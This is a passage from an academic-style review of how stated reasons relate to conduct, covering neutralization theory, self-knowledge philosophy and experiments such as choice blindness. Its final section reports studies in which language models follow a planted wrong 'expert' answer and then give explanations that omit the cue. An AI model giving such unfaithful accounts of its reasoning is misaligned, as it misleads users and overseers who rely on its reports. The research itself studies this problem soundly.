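Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used data from an evaluation of a gang-resistance programme in American schools and sorted the young people into four groups by how their excuses and offences developed between the ages of 12 and 16. The groups were stable and followed parallel paths, so those who accepted the most excuses also offended the most throughout. A further analysis found what they called a recursive, causal effect of neutralization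 on delinquency. "Recursive" here means that influence runs one way, from excuses to offences. A one-way model can fit the data well even when offences also lead to excuses, so this finding contradicts the New Hampshire result less directly than it seems to.

The stable groups pose a difficulty for the original theory. Sykes and Matza described an excuse as something a person uses to let himself break a particular rule on a particular occasion. If a boy accepts about as many excuses at 16 as he did at 12, his excuses can't by themselves explain why he stole on Friday and not on Thursday. They could help explain it only in combination with something that did change, such as a till being left unattended.

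Some of the disagreement may arise because one excuse can fit more than one category. "The shop can afford it" denies that anyone was hurt, but it also hints that the shop is greedy and deserves to lose a jacket. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* cites a warning by Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes that many of the techniques overlap, which may be one reason why findings are inconsistent. Two researchers who both think they are measuring denial of injury could be asking about rather different beliefs.

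### Excusing what has not happened yet

Maruna and Copes also raised a more basic objection in their 2005 review of five decades of neutralization research. They questioned how someone could neutralize an act before committing it. They thought the theory had received mixed support partly because criminologists used it to explain why people start offending, and proposed that excuses help to explain why people continue or stop offending.

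The objection fails if taken literally. A boy can expect to feel guilty about a theft he hasn't yet committed, and Sykes and Matza wrote about deflecting disapproval in advance. The employee with the expense claim can imagine his manager asking about the dinner and try out an answer before he fills in the form.

Whether people usually do this is a separate question. A thirteen-year-old whose friend dares him to take a chocolate bar may take it within seconds and think of an excuse on the way home. If he steals from the same shop the following week, he already has the excuse before he acts. When people repeat an act, then, there is no single answer to whether the excuse or the act comes first. This would explain why Minor found the strongest link among students who had already done what they were excusing, and it is consistent with the New Hampshire finding that behaviour had the larger effect.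 In 1984 Minor published a paper that treated neutralization as a hardening process.

His original result may have a simpler explanation, though. Very few of the students who had never been in a fight may have got into one between the two surveys, which would have made it hard to tell whether their excuses predicted fighting. Four decades later, the handbook chapter *Neutralization* (2021) concluded that neutralizations play an important role in the decision to offend, but it still listed whether they come before deviant behaviour as one of the theory's unsettled issues.

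Murphy's *Anticipatory Accounts* (2004) addressed the objection more directly by studying reasons people gave for things they had not yet done. She argued that sociologists had neglected this half of Mills's programme. In her longitudinal study of how 36 women fed their babies, thirty intended to breastfeed and stressed how good it was for the baby, so giving up would fall short of their own standards. Seventeen of the thirty nevertheless described in detail what might lead them to give up, and these women were much more likely to give up than those who had not.

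This shows that people prepare excuses in advance even when they aren't criminals and haven't done anything wrong. Murphy also took it as support for Mills's hypothesis, but that conclusion is harder to accept. A woman who found breastfeeding painful with her first child has good reason to mention pain before the second is born, and to stop if the pain returns. Her account may accurately predict what she does without affecting it.

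The other thirteen women presumably also knew that mothers can give up because of pain or exhaustion, and that their friends would understand. If so, all the women had these reasons available, and the two groups differed in whether the women had applied them to themselves and said so to an interviewer. The study is therefore better evidence about rehearsing a reason than about living in a circle that accepts it. To test whether the circle matters, a researcher would have to compare otherwise similar circles that accept different reasons for giving up.

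In *Talking Your Self into It*, Winchester and Green (2019) compared people who had become involved in religion with people who had taken up mixed martial arts, a combat sport. In both groups, they found that the reasons people gave to justify having started could later motivate them to continue. For example, a man might go to his first class because his brother wants company, but tell his colleagues that he is learning to fight because he needs more discipline. At first this is just something to say. A year later, his brother has given up, but the man still goes to train, even in bad weather, because he thinks a disciplined person would.

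His answer to his colleagues didn't report his motive when he first gave it, but the same words could now do so. Mills expected a similar change in his Rotary Club businessman. Winchester and Green take this to mean that we shouldn't classify a stated motive once and for all as either a justification or a motivation.

A sceptic could say that a year of training would have taught the man to value discipline whatever he had told his colleagues. Coaches talk about discipline constantly, and people who dislike being told what to do tend to leave. To test this, we could compare him with another beginner who trained just as hard under the same coach but had told people that he only wanted to lose weight. If that man also trains on wet Tuesdays for the sake of discipline, what the first man told his colleagues probably made little difference.

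### Picking a principle from a list

When moral ideas affect what people do, they may not be the ideas people can put into words. Stephen Vaisey's *Motivation and justification* (2009) used the National Study of Youth and Religion, a panel survey of young Americans. In interviews, the teenagers couldn't state clear principles for telling right from wrong. But the survey also asked them to choose how they would decide what to do when they weren't sure what was right, from a list that included doing what would make them happy and following God's word. Their choices strongly predicted the behaviour they reported three years later.

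Vaisey compared an interview to describing a suspect to a sketch artist, and a survey question to picking the suspect out of a line-up. Many people who can't describe a face can still recognize it. Similarly, a girl might reliably do whatever she thinks her faith requires. She might recognize this when she sees it on a list, but talk vaguely about gut feeling when an interviewer asks.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a justification influences action by being said, even silently. It also affects how we should read the panel studies of delinquency. Their questionnaires offered young people excuses and asked whether they accepted them, so they too tested whether people recognized a justification more than whether they could produce one. A boy who agrees that some people deserve a beating may never have said so to himself before a fight. If his agreement predicts that he will fight,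 the cause could be a general outlook that the questionnaire picked up.

Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, objected that Vaisey had not observed any behaviour. The teenagers ticked survey boxes about their principles in 2002 and about their conduct in 2005. Jerolmack and Khan suggested that the consistency between these answers may mainly show that filling in one survey is much like filling in another. They pointed out that Americans report going to church about twice as often as they actually go. A young man who thinks of himself as religious might choose God's word from the list at 16 and understate his drinking at 19, and his answers would fit together well.

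They use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in real situations from what they say. One of their examples is a study by Richard LaPiere, who travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple in the 1930s. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, they were refused service once. When LaPiere asked the same businesses six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. A more recent study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian found that employers were less accepting in practice than in a survey. Their survey answers implied that 61.7 percent would call back a black applicant with a criminal record, but only 14.7 percent did when such men applied.

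Their criticism also applies to the research on excuses, since Minor too relied on what students reported about themselves. A student who believes that everybody gets drunk at parties will find it easier to admit that he did. If two students were equally drunk and only the one with the excuse reports it, the excuse will seem to have caused the drinking, even though it only made him more willing to report it. Police records wouldn't solve this, because they leave out everyone who wasn't caught.

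But LaPiere's result doesn't show that acceptable reasons have no influence, and it may even support Mills's view. A hotel owner answering an enquiry could refuse Chinese guests by just saying no, but to turn away the polite couple at his desk, with LaPiere beside them, he needed a reason he was willing to give to their faces. Perhaps most owners couldn't find one. This is a guess, because nobody recorded what they were thinking, but it fits Mills's view that each situation has its own acceptable reasons. Jerolmack and Khan also think that both attitudes and actions depend on the situation people are in, which is why they recommend watching people over asking them. They make an exception for talk that has been shown to predict conduct, as talk about voting often does.

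### A cause behind both the excuse and the act

Even if researchers could record every theft by teenagers, they would still need to consider whether something else caused both the excuses and the thefts.

Among 200 hypothetical teenagers, 100 have friends who shoplift. Of these, 60 accept the excuse that shops can afford it, and 50 will shoplift this year. Of the other 100, 20 accept the excuse and 10 will shoplift. If the excuse has no effect, so that within each group those who accept it shoplift at the same rate as those who don't, then 30 + 2 = 32 of the 80 who accept it will shoplift, or 40 percent. Of the 120 who reject it, 20 + 8 = 28 will, or about 23 percent. Accepting the excuse therefore predicts shoplifting even though it has no effect, and it would do so even if everyone had answered the question about excuses months before stealing anything.

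Friends could realistically play this role. *Delinquent Peers, Beliefs, and Delinquent Behavior* analysed three waves of a study of young people in Rochester, New York, and concluded that one-way models were inadequate. Delinquent friends led to more delinquency, but friends, beliefs and behaviour also influenced one another over time. *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It* (Decrop and McCart, 2026) examined moral disengagement, a psychologist's term for much the same thing as neutralization. It followed 1,354 young people who had been in trouble with the law, surveying them eleven times over seven years. Their moral disengagement and their friends' delinquency declined together, and the two declines slowed at around the same time.

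A review of research on prisoners, *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, describes a study of 1,169 serious young offenders in which antisocial behaviour declined as moral disengagement did. They may have offended less because they believed their excuses less. But people in their early twenties also become less impulsive, find jobs and see less of their old friends, and any of these changes could reduce both the excuses and the offences.

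Researchers can allow for a shared cause if they have measured it. In the example of the 200 teenagers, comparing only those with shoplifting friends would make the apparent effect of the excuse disappear. Researchers can also compare each person with himself at different ages, which rules out the influence of anything about him that stays the same, such as where he was born. But this doesn't rule out things that change, such as a new friend who gives him the excuse and also invites him to steal.

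It would help to test a more specific prediction. If a boy accepts violence only against people who started the fight, his excuse should make him more likely to hit someone who hit him first, but not to beat up a stranger for his phone. A quick temper or a rough group of friends would probably make both more likely. Agnew's first condition, that people must think the excuse fits their situation, suggests this kind of test. Even in such a test, a boy who hopes to fight a particular rival has a reason to decide that the rival started it.

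The desire to do something is the hardest shared cause to remove, because neutralization theory itself requires it. A person who badly wants to do something he disapproves of is likely both to do it and to look for an excuse. The employee whose excuse is his unpaid overtime may have thought of it only because he was already set on claiming for the dinner, and his colleague may never have looked for an excuse because he didn't much want the money. To find out whether the excuse made any difference, someone would have to give it to randomly chosen employees and not to the others.

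## How giving a reason commits the speaker and changes later choices

Psychologists have run milder versions of that experiment, in which they ask randomly chosen people to give reasons for a preference and then see what those people choose. Some philosophers would expect the request to affect the choice, because they think people are often still making up their minds as they say what they want or intend.

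### Making up one's mind

A friend asks a woman whether she wants to move to Lisbon. She will probably think about the rents, the summers and the distance from her mother, rather than look for evidence about herself, such as how often she browses Portuguese flats. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people normally answer such questions by thinking about the thing they might want, and that this is why they can say what they want without studying themselves.

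Moran built on a remark by Gareth Evans, who noticed that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the world rather than her own mind. Moran extended this to intentions, and to desires that people have for reasons. His argument assumes that a person can properly answer "Do I want to move?" by answering "Is moving worth wanting?", and that her conclusion about what is worth wanting determines what she wants. If both assumptions are true, she comes to want the move by concluding that it is worth wanting, and this makes her "yes" true.

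But she might conclude that everything favours Lisbon and still feel relieved when the flat falls through. Moran accepted that attitudes can resist judgment. In one kind of case he discussed, someone in psychoanalysis accepts on her analyst's evidence that she feels betrayed by her brother, although she doesn't think he betrayed her. She knows about her feeling only as she might know about someone else's. So Moran's argument applies when a person's attitudes follow her reasoning, and how often they do is a question for psychologists. It doesn't apply to hunger or cravings, which don't go away when someone concludes there is no reason for them.

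### Living up to what one has said

In "Is 'Self-Knowledge' an Empirical Problem?" (1996) and later papers, Victoria McGeer argued that people are often right about their own minds because they act in ways that make what they say true. Other people use what we say about our minds to predict us, and object when we act otherwise. McGeer held that we learn to expect this and can usually adjust our conduct to fit our words.

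Suppose a man tells his sister he isn't angry about their father's will. If he then stops answering her calls, she will ask why. He can admit he is angry, or he can start picking up the phone and asking about her children. If he keeps this up for a year, he may really stop being angry, although he was angry when he denied it. McGeer's argument explains how his denial could become true, but it doesn't show that it was true when he made it. It also implies that he can lose his authority about his own feelings. If he has denied being angry before each of their last five quarrels, his sister has good reason to trust her judgment over his.

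J. David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), thought that people feel some pressure to live up to their words even when nobody else has heard them. In his view, people want to understand what they are doing while they do it, and an act makes sense to someone when it fits her account of herself, including what she has told herself she is about to do. Once she thinks "I'm going to the library," she has an extra motive to go there, because she would be puzzled to find herself walking to the pub. Her expectation helps to bring the trip about, so she can form it without first looking for evidence that she will go.

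This argument depends on how strongly people want to make sense to themselves. Most of us would be disturbed to find ourselves doing something we couldn't explain at all, but plenty of people who meant to go to the library go to the pub instead without feeling puzzled.

### A smoker who has decided to stop

Suppose a man who has smoked for twenty years tells his wife on New Year's Eve, "I've decided to stop," as he has in four previous years. On Moran's view, he is stating a decision, not predicting what he will do, so his wife doesn't refute him by pointing to those years. If he has thought it over and concluded that he will stop, he has decided to stop, even if he smokes again in January.

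The smoker can't rely on having decided, though, whenever a colleague offers him a cigarette. Moran discussed Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit, but finds when he approaches the table that his resolution doesn't hold him back. A resolution restrains someone only if he still stands by it.

McGeer's account is more useful for understanding what happens in January. Because the man has told his wife, he throws out the ashtrays and takes his coffee break when the smokers are back at their desks. She asks him every evening how it is going. This may help him stop even if he was half-hearted on New Year's Eve and spoke mainly to end an argument.

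The answer is less clear on Velleman's account. Lighting a cigarette would conflict with what the man has just said about himself, but it would fit his history of quitting in January and smoking again by the weekend. If he only wants to make sense to himself, he can do that by failing as usual. Velleman seems to need a further motive, such as wanting to be someone who keeps his word, to explain why the man would act on what he has just said.

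The man's reason is harder to settle than his intention. Suppose he adds that he is stopping for his daughter. He can decide that she is a good reason to stop and that he will think of her whenever he wants a cigarette, but not that thinking of her will be what stops him. If he would have started smoking again in February without an alarming chest scan, the scan is at least part of why he didn't.

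Once an act is over, deliberating settles even less about why the person did it. If a friend asks on Friday why the woman refused a promotion on Monday, she may consider whether her family was a good reason to refuse. If she concludes that it was, she has decided to stand by the refusal. But she hasn't answered her friend, because what moved her on Monday doesn't depend on what she concludes on Friday. Bortolotti's shopper Swati also replaced the question of why she chose her stockings with the question of what she could say in their favour.

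The case is slightly different if the post is still open and the woman could ring the manager on Friday afternoon. Saying "I'm refusing for the family" can then help shape her reason for continuing to refuse.

So an avowal can settle what the speaker now believes and intends, and what she wants when her wants follow her reasons. It can also help bring about what she does later. But it can't settle what she craves, why she acted last week, or what anyone else wants. A woman who says "We've decided to move to Lisbon" settles nothing if her husband hasn't agreed.

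### Choosing the same faces again

We can't tell from these arguments how much difference a stated reason makes. Johansson and colleagues followed up their 2005 experiment by testing what people chose after explaining a choice they hadn't made. Forty people chose the face they found more attractive from each of fifteen pairs and explained six of their choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had secretly swapped the faces. The participants rated both faces in each of the six pairs, then chose from all fifteen pairs again, without any swaps. Finally, they rated each face on its own.

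When the experimenter had not swapped the faces, people chose the same face again 93.3 percent of the time. When they had missed a swap, they returned to their original choice only 43.8 percent of the time, and otherwise chose the face they had first rejected and then mistakenly defended. In the final ratings, people also found rejected faces more attractive if the experimenter had swapped them in for the chosen ones.

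This design avoids a problem that Keith Chen and Jane Risen had identified in earlier research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In a typical experiment, people rate some pictures, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate the pictures again. They usually rate the chosen picture higher than before. But ratings measure liking imperfectly, and a person's choice is further evidence of which picture they liked better all along. So their second ratings should favour the chosen picture even if choosing it had no effect. Chen and Risen demonstrated this by having people rate the pictures twice before choosing. The second ratings still moved toward the picture people later chose.

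In the experiment with faces, the experimenter decided at random which choices to swap, so an existing preference can't explain why people later favoured the face they had been handed. But they also spent longer looking at that face, which might have made them like it more. To check this, the researchers had another group look at one face from a pair for ten seconds, without misleading them about which they had chosen. People chose consistently 88.3 percent of the time after looking at their chosen face and 78.3 percent of the time after looking at the rejected one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a parallel group that experienced the card trick, consistency fell from 83.3 to 61.6 percent.

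But Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of explaining a swapped choice from that of believing one had made it. The second choice also came later in the same session, so it can't show whether the change lasted. In a 2014 study that Strandberg and colleagues cite, Taya and colleagues found that false feedback about people's choices of faces changed their preferences in the short term but had no effect a week later.

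### Arguing for the wrong answer

The political experiment by Strandberg and colleagues is more informative about explanations because only half of the participants had to give one. Everyone rated twelve proposals from 0 to 100, including one to return control of Swedish schools from local authorities to the state. They then went over four of their answers, two of which the tablet had secretly reversed. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 232 new participants.

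People corrected about half of the altered answers, and their attitudes barely changed when they did. When they accepted an altered answer, their attitudes moved toward it. The estimates from both experiments together imply roughly the following average shifts.

| What people did with a false answer they accepted | Shift minutes later | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed it | 20 points | 10 points |
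| Also argued for it | 30 points | 20 points |

A week later, people were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer for 41 percent of the altered answers they had accepted in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second. For answers the tablet hadn't altered, the figures were 12 and 17 percent.

The 10-point difference between the two groups is the main evidence that arguing for an answer has its own effect. But the comparison leaves out the answers people corrected, and those who had to explain themselves corrected more of them, about 55 percent compared with about 45. Someone who starts explaining why she supports a proposal may realize that she doesn't. The false answers that went uncorrected after people tried to explain them may have been those on which their original opinions were weakest. If so, these people might have shifted further even without arguing.

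We can estimate how much this selection matters. Suppose explaining led people to correct an extra 10 percent of all the altered answers, and that accepting those answers would not have shifted their attitudes. People who only confirmed their answers accepted about 55 percent of the altered ones and shifted by an average of 20 points. Removing the answers that caused no shift leaves 45 percent, with an average shift of 20 × 55/45, or about 24 points. People who explained their answers shifted by about 30 points, so this kind of selection probably explains some of the difference but not all of it.

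Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, arguing made no significant difference in either experiment. We would expect this if having to explain an answer helps some people notice that it is wrong and pushes the others further toward it.

The second experiment also timed the explanations, which lasted between 36 and 255 seconds. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who talked longer did not shift significantly more. Perhaps having any reason at all matters more than having a lot to say, although people who talk longer don't necessarily give more reasons.

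### Jams and posters

People in these experiments were defending opinions they thought they already held, whereas Timothy Wilson studied what happens when people analyse their reasons before they state a preference or make a choice. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. According to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each of five jams before rating them, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of students who wrote about their majors had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with only 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons.

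In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with other students' evaluations of the courses. But a student who disagrees with the experts about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since she may enjoy a jam they rate poorly.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked people what they thought of a choice weeks after making it. They showed 43 women five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break." Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. The experimenter then let each woman choose a poster to take home.

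Of the 21 women who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When another experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. The measure of satisfaction included how much they said they liked the poster, whether they had put it on a wall, and whether they planned to keep it over the summer.

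Wilson and colleagues think the women focused on what was easy to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is beautiful about a painting of water lilies. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although women who hadn't analysed their reasons mostly disliked these posters. Their ratings then closely followed the reasons they had just written, with an average correlation of 0.93. By the time of the telephone call, they had presumably stopped thinking about those reasons and returned to their usual taste.

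This explanation fits the choices better than it fits the dissatisfaction. It implies that analysing reasons causes regret mainly among women who were persuaded to take a humorous poster. They were the least satisfied, but the researchers reached only six of them. The women who took an art poster after analysing their reasons were also less satisfied than those who took one without doing so, which the explanation doesn't predict. Maybe thinking up faults in the Monet made some of them notice those faults whenever they looked at it.

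The MIT Press Reader offers other explanations of the jam result. The students may have tried to match their ratings to their reasons because they thought the experimenter would check. Most also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have forgotten how some jams tasted and relied on whatever was easy to describe. In an early version of the study, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but that sample is too small to settle the question.

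The article also describes failed replications, but they tested a different claim, that people make better choices after a distraction than after conscious thought. An experiment with almost 400 participants found no such advantage. Wilson claimed that analysing reasons changes people's preferences, so this result doesn't refute him. A 1999 study by Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine provides better support for his view. Basketball fans in the study predicted the results of games less accurately if they had first analysed their reasons. Accuracy is easier to judge here, because a team either wins or loses. Still, the studies of jams and posters were small enough that their estimates could be quite inaccurate.

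### Four explanations of the change

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is one of at least four psychological explanations for these effects, and it is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes the idea that we might learn our own preferences the way we learn other people's, by watching behaviour and rationalizing it. For example, someone who hears herself defend a tax may conclude that she supports it.

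According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their attitudes conflict with their actions, and may change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. Wilson's explanation is that giving reasons directs people's attention to whatever is easiest to say. A third explanation, closer to McGeer's, is that people don't want to look inconsistent to whoever heard their reasons.

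Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception over dissonance as an explanation. They cite research in which people's pupils dilated when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that those who missed it felt no conflict. Pupil dilation is only indirect evidence of discomfort, but it is hard to see how people could be troubled by an inconsistency they hadn't noticed.

Wanting to look consistent can't easily explain the result with the posters. The experimenter told the women they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, threw the pages away in front of them, and was out of the room when they chose their posters. But in the political experiment, people gave their reasons aloud to an experimenter, so an audience may have had some effect.

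The evidence for dissonance has become less secure. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported an experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote essays against their own opinions. Dissonance theory predicts that writers who felt free to refuse would change their attitudes more than those who had little choice, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. The two groups ended up with similar attitudes, although people who had freely argued against their own opinion differed from people who had written about something neutral. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) stressed that the team had tested only one way of producing dissonance and hadn't tried to refute the theory.

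Bem's self-perception theory doesn't explain this result much better. If a researcher orders you to write an essay, you learn little about your opinions from writing it, so the theory also predicts that choice matters. The result fits more easily with the idea that people are affected by the arguments they have just thought of.

Researchers could tell the four explanations apart by changing one thing at a time, either while people are giving a reason or afterward.

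| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Reveal that the answer was false before asking again | The attitude returns to where it started |
| Dissonance reduction | Let people blame any discomfort on something else, such as a pill | The attitude shifts less |
| Commitment before an audience | Keep the later choice secret from whoever heard the reason | The later choice shifts less |
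| Attention to what is easy to say | Have people argue the same case as an exercise, knowing that it isn't their own opinion | The attitude shifts just as much |

The explanations can also be true together. A woman may write more good things about the cat poster because they are easier to put into words, then look at her list and conclude that she likes it. Attention would then explain what she wrote, and self-perception why she came to like the poster.

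Moran's account suggests that if researchers revealed the swap, a participant might instead say, "I didn't think so before, but I do now," and defend her new opinion with the arguments she had given for the false answer. She would have made up her mind about the proposal while trying to explain an opinion she had never held. This is a strange way to change one's mind, but not obviously a bad one if the arguments are good.

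### When later conduct matches the stated reason

Suppose a researcher who knows nothing about the card trick hears a man explain why he prefers one of two faces. Ten minutes later, she sees him choose the same face again, and she takes this as confirmation that he preferred it from the start. How much should the match increase her confidence? She can work it out as follows:

odds after the match = odds before the match × P(match if he originally preferred it) / P(match if he didn't)

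The results from Johansson and colleagues give rough values. People who defended the face they had really chosen chose it again 93.3 percent of the time. If mistakenly defending the other face had no effect, people who did so should later choose it only about 6.7 percent of the time, which is how often people changed their minds without a swap. A match would then multiply the odds that the explanation is true by 93.3/6.7, or about 14. But people who had missed a swap chose the face they had mistakenly defended 56.2 percent of the time, so a match multiplies the odds by only 93.3/56.2, or about 1.7. If the researcher began by thinking the man's explanation was as likely to be false as true, the match should raise her confidence to 62 percent, rather than the 93 percent it would reach if defending a face had no effect on later choices.

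These figures come from choices between photographs, made a few minutes apart, so we can't use them to judge how much to trust a man who has given the same reason for a year. Stating a motive could have a weaker effect in ordinary life, because nobody swaps our choices, or a stronger one, because we repeat our reasons to people who remember them.

A mismatch between a stated reason and later behavior can also mislead. A student who writes that she likes the cat poster because it is funny may be accurately describing how she feels that afternoon. If the poster is under her bed by the end of term, her preference didn't last, but she may still have been right about it when she wrote.

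Suppose the smoker hasn't touched a cigarette for a year and often says that he stopped for his daughter. He leaves parties early when other people start smoking, and he keeps her photograph where he used to keep his lighter. These habits are good evidence that she is one of his reasons now. They are much weaker evidence that she was why he decided to stop, because she may have become a reason through his repeatedly saying that she was. His wife would learn more about why he stopped from something he did before he gave anyone his reason, such as booking the chest scan in December without telling her.

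## Whether an AI system's explanation matches its computation

Researchers can't take the smoker back to December and cancel his chest scan to see whether he still stops smoking, but they can run a similar test on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can give it the same question twice with one sentence changed and compare the answers. They can also read and alter the numbers inside it while it runs.

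A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token by running a calculation, called a forward pass, over all the text so far. Suppose a user asks which city is furthest north, Rome, Madrid or New York, and adds that an expert chose New York. The model answers "New York," although Rome is slightly further north. When the user asks why, the model writes, "Because New York has much colder winters." It produces this explanation through new forward passes over a longer text, which includes the expert's opinion, the first answer and the new question.

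Another program could have written this sentence just from reading the conversation. But the second calculation can draw on the first. In most current models, a mechanism called attention lets each forward pass use internal values from earlier words, including those from the point where the model arrived at New York. If those values reflect the expert's influence, the model could use them in its explanation, which would then be a report. It could also work from the text alone, in which case the explanation would be a reconstruction.

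*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether models' explanations are introspective. It cites Sarkar's argument that a model explains an answer by the same process it uses to predict any other text, with no information about that process. The argument isn't conclusive, because a model might not need a separate mechanism for observing itself if attention already carries the relevant computed values forward to the explanation.

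*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) uses a distinction that Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew in 2020 between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, while a plausible one sounds reasonable to people. If the model answered "New York" because of the expert's opinion, the remark about winters is plausible but unfaithful. Readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so developers who train models to write explanations that people like may make those explanations more plausible but less faithful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) attributes this trade-off to earlier research.

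### What the user is asking for

Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that people who ask a model "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, not a trace of the model's internal activity. A model can give such reasons, and they will be good if its training fits the subject. Some complaints that models can't explain themselves may therefore misunderstand the question. Choi thinks people explain themselves the same way, since nobody explains a remark by describing the activity of her neurons.

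For many questions, an AI system's explanation doesn't need to match how the system computed its answer. A student who asks why a third plus a quarter is seven twelfths wants to hear about common denominators. She can check the explanation herself, and it doesn't matter to her whether the model did the sum that way.

But Choi's two options leave out which consideration moved the woman to refuse the promotion, which is what her friend wanted to know. A description of her neurons wouldn't have answered the friend's question, and neither would a good reason that hadn't influenced her. "An expert chose New York" is also a consideration we can state in ordinary words, and it either affected the model's answer or didn't. So an explanation can be faithful without describing the calculation step by step, although we may have to study the calculation to find out whether it is faithful.

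A user needs a faithful explanation when she wants to predict what the system will do next, or to change the result. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan because of her postcode, but the explanation it generates is that her income is too low. She could get a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again. The bank's auditors would also want to know about the postcode, and a programmer trying to remove its influence might need to trace the mechanism itself.

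Even a faithful explanation may not help the applicant much. If her income and her short credit history were each enough for a refusal, the explanation could correctly give her income as a reason, but she would still be refused if she raised it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that standard measures can't count this as a fault in the explanation. They compare the reasons she was given with the model's behaviour, but she needs to know every reason that would have been enough on its own.

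### Planting a cue

The usual way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful to its computation is to add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson tested people in much the same way. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) builds on two earlier studies of this kind. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning could systematically leave out a feature that had been shown to drive their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models used hints, they said so in only a minority of cases. Both teams studied reasoning that models wrote before answering, and that reasoning may itself affect the answer.

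Eftekharizadeh gave three models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each beginning with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)," where X was always a wrong option. The models chose that option about 22 percent of the time without the sentence, and adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. After the models answered, the prompt continued "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and they completed the sentence. Two of them credited the expert in less than 2 percent of their explanations, and the third in 6.4 percent.

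These models were small, and their explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert. The word "because" may also have prompted the models to argue for the chosen option, as the interviewer's question prompted Bortolotti's shopper Swati to argue for hers. The omissions still matter if readers take such an argument as an account of what produced the answer.

One of the models, Qwen3-8B, mentioned the expert in 3.1 percent of the cases where it had followed the expert and 16.7 percent of the cases where it had not. For this model, a mention was therefore a sign that the expert's opinion had probably not determined the answer. Counting mentions only among the answers that changed would not reveal this.

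Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, each with and without an expert's opinion. The opinion changes 40 of the answers, and the model's explanation mentions it in 10 of those 40, or 25 percent. How strongly a mention indicates that the opinion changed the answer depends on how often the model also mentions the opinion in the other 60 cases, where the answer stayed the same.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives definitions that allow us to calculate this. Influence is 1 if the inserted material changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Mention is 1 if the explanation cites the material and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation between the two across all the questions is

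φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In the example, 10 of the changed answers have a mention (a) and 30 don't (b). The 60 unchanged answers are split between those with a mention (c) and those without (d).

| Mentions among the 60 unchanged answers | Correlation | What a mention implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | The opinion changed the answer |
| 15 | 0 | Nothing either way |
| 30 | −0.25 | The opinion is less likely than usual to have changed the answer |

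In the first row, a reader can trust every mention of the opinion but can't infer much when the model doesn't mention it. In the second, the model mentions the opinion a quarter of the time, whether or not the opinion changed its answer. A researcher who looked only at the 40 changed answers could not tell these two cases apart.

The definition of influence also excludes anything that doesn't change the answer. The expert's opinion might make a model more confident of an answer it would have given anyway, and an explanation that mentioned the opinion would then count as a mistake. The woman's dislike of the manager raised the same difficulty, since she might have refused without it.

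### What an omission leaves open

In 30 of the 40 cases in the example, the explanation leaves out something that changed the answer, so it is incomplete, whatever happened inside the model. This omission does not by itself show that the expert's opinion played no part in producing the explanation, or that the explanation was just a story that fitted the answer.

Eftekharizadeh argues that a transcript can't show whether the calculation behind an explanation used a cue the explanation doesn't mention, such as an expert's opinion, because the text can be exactly the same either way. The opinion might, for instance, make the explanation sound more confident or lead the model to favour technical arguments, even if the word "expert" never appears. Similarly, a man who leaves a party with the excuse of a headache knows why he is leaving, but his excuse doesn't show that he knows.

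The 10 mentions don't prove much about access either. Anyone who reads the opinion in the prompt could guess that a model would follow an expert. The model may make the same guess, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, so a correct mention could be a reconstruction.

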